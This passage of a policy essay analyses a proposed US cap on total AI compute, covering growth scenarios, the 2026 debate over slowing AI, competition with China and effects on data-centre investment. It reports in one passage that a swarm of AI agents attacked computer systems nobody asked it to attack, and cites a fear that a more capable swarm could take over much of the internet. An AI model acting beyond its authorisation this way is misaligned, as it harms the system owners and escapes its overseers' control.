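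| Yearly growth | Review begins | Limit binds | Cut a year later, fixed limit | Cut a year later, doubling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | April 2029 | September 2032 | 33% | none |
| 2.5-fold (forecast) | January 2028 | July 2029 | 60% | 20% |
| 4-fold | August 2027 | August 2028 | 75% | 50% |

With fourfold growth, the limit binds eleven months earlier than forecast, and Congress has only a year between the start of the review and the binding date, instead of eighteen months. The date falls less than three months before the 2028 presidential election, so compute users would face their first shortage during the campaign. At the forecast growth rate, the limit would bind under a president who had been in office for six months and had probably not signed the law.

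Letting the limit double each year makes the adjustment much less abrupt, which probably makes the limit more likely to stay in force. But it also gives up the goal of holding total compute at ten times today's level. The limit rises to twenty times today's level one year after the binding date, and to eighty times after three years.

The regulator could respond to fast growth by lowering the limit, since algorithms may be improving quickly too. Companies would then face both an earlier date and a lower limit. It would be more practical for the law to specify what the review must measure, such as total compute, permit prices and the capability of the best models, so that the debate in 2027 or 2028 at least starts from agreed figures.

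### The 2026 debate over slowing down

Congress is not close to passing such a law, but support for slowing AI grew quickly in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Lifland and colleagues, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not name a limit.

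In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

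Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Current models can show researchers what goes wrong, so an extra year or two would be useful. The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Seven months earlier, it had dropped its own promise to pause.

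The second step raises a problem under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support and, according to the Associated Press, asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit that Congress imposes on every company avoids this problem because it requires no private agreement among them.

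President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month. On 29 September he met technology executives, including Amodei, at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He also backed building more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

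Amodei (2026) kept pressing for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He listed speed limits among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, but called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

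In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China. If no good method is ready, they will use crude ones, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models. Leicht divides the options into limits on inputs such as compute, safety tests that companies must pass before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress. A lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

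Leicht considers input limits easy to measure and easy to agree to, because they ask companies to spend more of their compute on products and less on research. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make such a shift, and David Sacks, who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, has similarly argued for putting compute into products. But Leicht thinks these limits are fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies using outside compute or mislabelling research. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company that reports using 15% on research might be using 21%.

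Limits on pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, also have this weakness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to stay within the limit. The three researchers would still include loss limits in a wider set of rules.

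The worked draft avoids the labelling problem because it counts all chips, whatever they are used for, but companies would find it harder to agree to. The 15% cap lets them keep expanding their products, while a limit on installed chips eventually stops that too.

### Rivals, incumbents and better algorithms

The most common objection is that a country that limits itself will lose to one that doesn't. Amodei had argued, before changing position, that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on. We can use the worked draft to estimate how long a lead would last. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has four times as much AI compute as China, and that both grow 2.5-fold a year until the American limit binds in July 2029. If China kept growing at that rate, it would catch up about eighteen months later.

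Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and can steal American algorithms. This holds only while Chinese companies are behind, and nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on American work. Congress could also suspend the limit automatically if China's compute reached half the American total. But in the example that would happen only nine months after the limit began to bind, and American companies would gain from exaggerating China's progress.

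A joint limit solves the problem if both countries keep to it, but they would have to agree on how to divide it. If each country could have ten times its present compute, the United States would keep its fourfold lead. If they split the same total equally, the American limit would bind after two years and the Chinese one after three and a half. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept a deal because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would therefore have to give up some of its lead to get an agreement.

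The agreement would also have to last. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the Plan A team puts the chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%, and individual members give the whole plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening. The essay's main objection is that the plan assumes the political change it needs. Astral Codex Ten accepts that delay is risky, because arms treaties tend to break down and better technology makes secret projects easier. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

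Another objection is that limits protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman and Elon Musk, who lead other large AI companies, also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Public permit auctions and an exemption for small users would partly address this. Bornstein and Bedi think a permit market could even help efficient small companies by letting them sell spare allowances. But a limit on total compute makes renting chips more expensive for everyone, and a start-up without its own chips will suffer more than a company that already has permits for a million chips.

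The last objection is that companies can make better models without more compute. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed more efficient methods after American export rules cut it off from the best chips. A compute limit might push American companies to do the same. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang" if governments delay only the large training runs. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and models would improve sharply when the runs resumed.

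Lifland's remedy is to limit research compute as well, since companies need it to test new algorithms. The worked draft also limits research compute, but only from the binding date, and a company can protect its research by cutting service to customers. Adding a separate cap on research compute to the draft would bring back the labelling problem.

### Whether a slack limit would change what companies build

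A limit on total compute should affect data centres before it affects chips, because buildings and power connections last much longer than chips and developers plan them years ahead. Suppose a site costs $10 billion excluding chips, opens in mid-2028, and would earn $1.5 billion a year for 15 years. At a 10% discount rate, those earnings are worth $11.4 billion. If the limit binds a year after opening and the owner can then fill only half the site, the owner loses about $5 billion of that value. The project is worth building only if the chance that the government keeps the limit is below about 28%. If the site earned $2 billion a year, that threshold would rise to 78%.

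The slack limit therefore stops the least profitable sites first, and its effect depends heavily on how likely investors think the law is to survive. If they put that chance at 52%, the same as for Plan A's agreement after ten years, they would cancel the weaker site and build the stronger one. They might put it far lower while the president is promoting data centres.

The limit could also temporarily increase building, because a developer who doubts that later sites will fill may hurry to open one before the binding date. Companies could not get more of the free permits in the worked draft by hurrying, since those permits cover only chips installed before the bill. The limit could change what companies build whether total spending on data centres rises, falls or stays level.

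To tell whether companies respond to the limit, researchers would have to look at the dates of planned projects. If companies do respond, the number of sites due to open after the date the limit is expected to bind should fall relative to the number due before it, and the dividing line should move when forecasts of that date change. Data centres that don't run AI make a useful comparison, because they need the same builders and power connections but the limit doesn't cover them. Applications for grid connections would reveal plans years before construction.

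Advance permit prices would also provide evidence, especially in how they respond to political news. A vote that made repeal more likely should lower permit prices and raise the share prices of companies planning data centres for the 2030s, while a fall in demand for AI should lower both. Meng and Rode used share prices and betting odds in a similar way to study the American climate bill.

Existing data on the American chip rule allow a weak test. From January to May 2025, companies planning large data centres in India or Poland had reason to expect a limit that did not apply in Japan or Germany. A researcher could compare the plans companies announced for the two groups of countries in those months. But four months is a short time for projects this large, and many companies probably expected the new administration to drop the rule, so finding no difference would be little evidence of how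 investors respond to a limit they believe in.
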